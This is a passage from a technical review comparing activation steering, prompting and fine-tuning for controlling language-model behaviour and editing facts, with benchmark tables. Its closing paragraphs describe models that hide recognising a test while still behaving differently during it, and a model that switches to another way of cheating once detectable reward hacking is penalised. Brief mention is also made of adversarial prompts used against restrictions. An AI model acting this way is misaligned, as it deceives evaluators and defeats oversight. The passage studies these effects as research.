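For the prompting entry, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which uses gradient descent to find a single direction that both detects the concept and makes the example answers more likely. It was the only steering method that performed nearly as well as prompting and fine-tuning, and it did so only in the smaller model.

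The benchmark counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, but LoReFT changes activations, as steering does, and leaves the weights unchanged. So the table doesn't show that changing weights works better than changing activations. The successful methods that changed activations were trained to produce the wanted answers, whereas the difference of means is calculated with a fixed formula. Training didn't always work, though, since a simpler trained vector averaged 0.026, the lowest score of all.

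Prompting also improved most with the larger model, while the difference of means didn't improve. We would expect this widening gap if Sutton's argument is right, but two model sizes are weak evidence, and each model had its own list of concepts.

The difference of means did much better at detecting concepts in text. It scored 0.942, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, slightly higher than asking a language model (0.929). The linear probe scored 0.940 at detection despite being almost useless for steering, so a direction can be good for monitoring a model even if it is bad for changing it.

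Prompting has an advantage in this test because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and every concept in AxBench comes with a written description. The scoring also checks for only a few side effects, so a vector could pass even if it made the model worse at mathematics, as many of Raj's vectors did.

### Better ways to choose SAE latents

The poor result for SAEs may be due more to the labels than to the latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) finds that most latents either respond to a concept in the input or push the output towards one, and few do both. Someone who picks a latent because it activates on text about coffee may get one that doesn't make the model write about coffee. Choosing latents by their effect on the output nearly tripled the SAE score in Gemma-2-9B. At one of the two layers, SAEs then did better than every other representation method.

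In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled latents using the tags people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. With labels from several of the forums, SAE steering roughly matched AxBench's LoRA score but still trailed prompting. But the LoRA score came from the original concepts, and prompting also improved with the new labels, so the new concepts may have been easier. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as a controlled form of damage and think it suits research better than finished products.

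### Success and coherence

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, tested simpler concepts and still found that prompting worked better than edits. They tried to make four models mention one of ten things, such as chess, coffee or yoga, while continuing open-ended prompts. An edit succeeded if the word appeared. A language model also scored the text for coherence, and its scores agreed well with human ratings.

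The most successful edits generally came from approximately inverting the logit lens's matrix, which gives a change to the activation that favours a chosen word. These edits worked about 50% of the time, and a variant with an extra trained step worked about 60% of the time. Both kept coherence within one point of normal. SAE latents, probes and steering vectors mostly did worse.

Asking the model to discuss the topic gave a better balance of success and coherence than any of the edits, in the three models that could follow such a request. Even at a well-chosen strength, boosting a yoga latent made Gemma name a yoga class in a tree as the coolest wildlife it had spotted. Prompting also generally did better at producing religious references, gendered language and French text, with the clearest advantage in French.

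A July 2026 study tested a more everyday use of steering, matching a person's writing preferences in summaries and emails. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, some preferences were much easier to steer than others. Vectors computed from examples of a style could have a weaker effect on the actual writing tasks, and adding several vectors at once weakened the traits under every combination method tested. This matters because people usually have more than one preference, and a prompt can list them all.

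### How trained steering caught up

The later improvements keep the form of the edit but change how researchers find its numbers. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training objective called RePS. It trains the vector so that adding it makes an answer containing the concept more likely than an ordinary answer, and removing its direction makes the ordinary answer more likely. RePS considerably narrowed the gap with prompting across Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights.

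Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, went further by treating a prompt as a kind of steering. They ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction to be sycophantic, for example, and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore made the strength depend on the activation h:

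h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and training chooses z, w and b. If w · h + b is 3 at one token and −2 at the next, the edit adds 3αz at the first token and nothing at the second. The most successful version applies such an edit at every layer, and training makes the resulting activations match those the prompt produces.

The table gives AxBench scores for concepts from layer 20 of each model.

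| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| One vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Constant vectors at every layer, trained to imitate prompting | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Variable-strength vectors at every layer, trained to imitate prompting | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The last method beat prompting in both models, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. Constant vectors trained the same way did almost as well, so the varying strength explains only part of the improvement. The method may also have benefited from example answers written for this benchmark by a stronger language model, while the prompted Gemma models wrote their own.

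Results on other tasks are mixed. The same method beat prompting at inducing three personality traits in all three models, by less than a point out of 100 in one and by 12 points in another. For instructions about format, the best steering method beat prompting in two of four models and lost in the other two, by 14 points in Gemma-2-9B. Some of those instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections to write, that a single vector can't supply. Adding steering to a prompt raised accuracy in all four models, by 7 to 24 points with one of the methods, but made the output somewhat less coherent.

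The most recent comparison, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), also finds that the best method depends on the task. Prompting was still the strongest method on AxBench, but the new steering method did better than prompting on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models.

Wang and Veitch's experiment on truthfulness had already shown that, within the same kind of edit, trained values work better than values set by a fixed recipe. These results extend that finding to hundreds of concepts. So learning has mostly replaced the hand-designed way of finding a steering vector, but researchers still steer by adding vectors to activations.

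### Fact editors against fine-tuning in 2022

Meng and colleagues ran the first large comparison on facts when they introduced MEMIT, which computes one joint update for many facts. They made 10,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J with four methods.

| Method | Edited questions correct | Rephrased questions correct | Unrelated questions correct | Time for 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 26.4% | 25.8% | 27.0% | – |
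| MEND | 19.4% | 18.6% | 22.4% | 98 seconds |
| ROME | 21.0% | 19.6% | 0.9% | 12.3 hours |
| Fine-tuning | 69.6% | 64.8% | 24.1% | 29 minutes |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 89.7% | 26.6% | 7.4 hours |

Plain fine-tuning easily beat two specialised editors, MEND and ROME, but lost to a third. Meng and colleagues thought fine-tuning beat those two because it optimised for all the facts together rather than one after another.

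On CounterFact, fine-tuning made the new answer more likely than the old one for 99.4% of the facts, compared with 98.9% for MEMIT. But only 46.9% of neighbouring facts stayed intact, compared with 73.7% for MEMIT, and the fine-tuned model's writing broke down into repetition. A measure of variety in the model's text fell from 622 to 294 after fine-tuning, but only to 620 after MEMIT.

### Training on all the facts together

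Many later papers dismissed fine-tuning as a weak baseline that overfits and forgets. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined the code behind such comparisons and found that it trained the model on one fact at a time until the model had memorised it, without returning to earlier facts. Ordinary fine-tuning goes through the whole dataset several times, updating the weights on a small batch of examples at each step.

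The two-entry example used for ROME shows why earlier edits need to be repeated. The Space Needle's key should return (1, 3), but a second edit, which repaired the unrelated key (1, 0), reduced the output to (1, 2). Making both edits again gives (1, 2.5), and a third round gives (1, 2.75). Each round halves the remaining error, so with enough rounds both keys return values close to the correct ones.

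Yang and colleagues first changed only the order of training, still updating on one fact at a time. With 1,000 zsRE facts and one common form of fine-tuning, the success rate rose from 75.3% to 99.7% in Llama 3, from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral and from 58.7% to 99.8% in Qwen2.5. In the old order, Llama 3's final success rate was 96% on the last 200 facts but 51% on the first 200. With another published version of fine-tuning, the success rate stayed at or near zero in either order because that version trained on only the last token of each answer.

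With the new order alone, Llama 3's average score on five general benchmarks still fell from 57.3% before editing to 39.3%. Small batches lessened the drop, since averaging the updates for several facts makes each step less erratic, but they slightly reduced success on rephrased questions.

The final method, LocFT-BF, makes repeated passes in small batches and trains a chosen part of the network. The table compares it with specialised editors after 3,000 zsRE edits. Each cell gives the share of edited questions answered correctly, with the share for rephrased questions in brackets.

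| Method | Llama 3, 8B | Mistral, 7B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2% (23.3%) | 24.3% (19.6%) | 39.6% (32.1%) |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5% (40.6%) | 3.3% (3.0%) | 2.7% (2.3%) |
| UltraEdit | 34.9% (22.7%) | 40.4% (23.4%) | 40.1% (19.8%) |
| RLEdit | 66.7% (59.4%) | 26.1% (19.5%) | 54.6% (47.6%) |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0% (75.8%) | 98.9% (49.6%) | 98.9% (74.4%) |

General ability hardly changed in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 and fell by about two points in Mistral. In a much larger test, with 100,000 edits to the 72-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, the model answered 99.8% of edited questions and 57.6% of rephrased ones, and its general ability score fell from 64.8% to 62.5%.

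RLEdit and UltraEdit did far better in Ma and colleagues' tests, scoring about 90% after 20,000 edits. Part of the difference may come from how answers were scored. Yang and colleagues made each model write its whole answer unaided, whereas many editing papers give the model the correct earlier tokens when checking each later one.

LocFT-BF scored lower than MEMIT on CounterFact's rephrased prompts in two of the three models: 33.2% against 48.5% in Llama 3, and 11.8% against 40.9% in Qwen2.5. These prompts put irrelevant text before the question. MEMIT and AlphaEdit both add random text during editing, which prepares the model for such prompts. With the same kind of extra training data, LocFT-BF outperformed both.

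Fine-tuning also has an advantage in this comparison that some developers won't have, because LocFT-BF can return to earlier facts while most of the other editors process each fact only once. If facts arrive over time, the developer has to keep the old ones and train on them again. This takes little compute for a few thousand short questions, so developers can usually do it. The results show that fine-tuning is the better way to write a known list of facts into a model, but they are weaker evidence for cases where facts arrive over time and earlier ones can't be reused.

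Gupta and colleagues found that a model lost earlier edits faster with single-layer fine-tuning than with ROME. They made those edits one after another, so the order of training may have caused much of the loss.

Neither comparison included the simplest alternative, putting the new fact in the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested their models right after editing, so it isn't known whether facts written this way survive later fine-tuning better than facts written by ROME.

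### What people still choose

LocFT-BF replaces the editing formula with gradient descent, but people still choose which weights it can change. Training all the weights, or several layers at once, worked poorly and disrupted the model's general abilities. Yang and colleagues therefore tested each layer separately, training the whole layer, its attention component, its MLP component or one of two MLP matrices. In Llama 3, this gave 160 sets of weights to test.

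Changing the weights in nearly any place could teach the model the new facts, much as Hase and colleagues had found with ROME. The model handled rephrasing best when the changes were in early layers, and kept the most general ability when they were in later ones. The researchers gave priority to general ability and chose one MLP matrix in layer 22 of Llama 3, one in layer 6 of Qwen2.5, and the whole of layer 23 in Mistral. Because they based this choice on zsRE and three of the five general benchmarks, the zsRE results are probably slightly inflated, but success was just as high on two other large sets of facts and a medical one.

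A full search for the best layer to edit would have taken too much computation in larger models, so the researchers reused either the same layer number or the same relative depth, which turned layer 6 of 28 into layer 19 of 80 (counting from zero). Both rules gave at least 98% success with 1,000 edits. Success on rephrased questions fell from 83.4% in the 7-billion-weight model to 65–68% in the 72-billion-weight one. Because the researchers didn't search for a better layer in the larger model, the drop could come from its size or from the choice of layer.

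Training was also easy to move to a different architecture. ROME-style editors need rebuilding for mixture-of-experts models, but in a small model of this kind, training one matrix in an expert shared across tokens worked for 96.3% of 1,000 edits.

People used to supply a theory of how the network stores facts, and now they only choose which matrix to train. Brooks similarly pointed out that people still designed the structure within which convolutional networks learned.

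### Where an internal edit may still be better

Edits have a measured advantage over prompts when someone tries to override an instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues used steering to stop a model from mentioning a concept, then tried to break the restriction with adversarial prompts. The attacks defeated written instructions but not the trained edits. The user's text can contradict an instruction in the prompt, but it can't switch off a program that changes the activations. Fine-tuning might also resist such attacks, so this is mainly an argument against relying on prompts.

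Scarce data might also favour an edit, because a single vector has far fewer parameters to learn than a LoRA. The closest test is in Gemma-2-9B, where RePS had only 72 pairs of answers for each concept. A single vector scored 0.892, and a LoRA trained with the same objective scored 0.631. In Gemma-2-2B the order reversed, with 0.606 for the vector and 0.793 for the LoRA. These tests didn't vary the number of examples, so they don't show that scarcity caused the vector's advantage.

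Editing has a clearer advantage in speed, but the fastest edits have been unreliable. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per fact in Llama 3 when it trained on 3,000 facts together. At that rate, retraining on the whole collection to add one more fact would take about 13 minutes. UltraEdit needs about 0.2 seconds to add a fact, but only 35% of its edits worked in the same test. MEND was also much faster than fine-tuning in 2022, but after 10,000 edits GPT-J was less accurate on the edited questions than before. A developer who can wait and add new facts in batches has much less reason to use a faster editor.

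Steering is easy to reverse, but developers can also delete a prompt or detach a LoRA. None of these comparisons measures a case where an edit was the better choice because it could be reversed.

The remaining argument is that training against a behaviour may teach a model to hide it. For example, if a developer penalises a model for saying that it recognises a test, the model may stop saying so but still behave differently during tests. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided that risk because it lasted only for the evaluation, but there was no version trained for the same purpose to compare it with. In the nearest measured case, Ward and colleagues' work on reward hacking, penalising detectable cheating led the model to cheat in another way, while gradient routing almost eliminated cheating. But gradient routing is a training method, so this result is stronger evidence for controlling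 where a model learns something than for editing a finished model.
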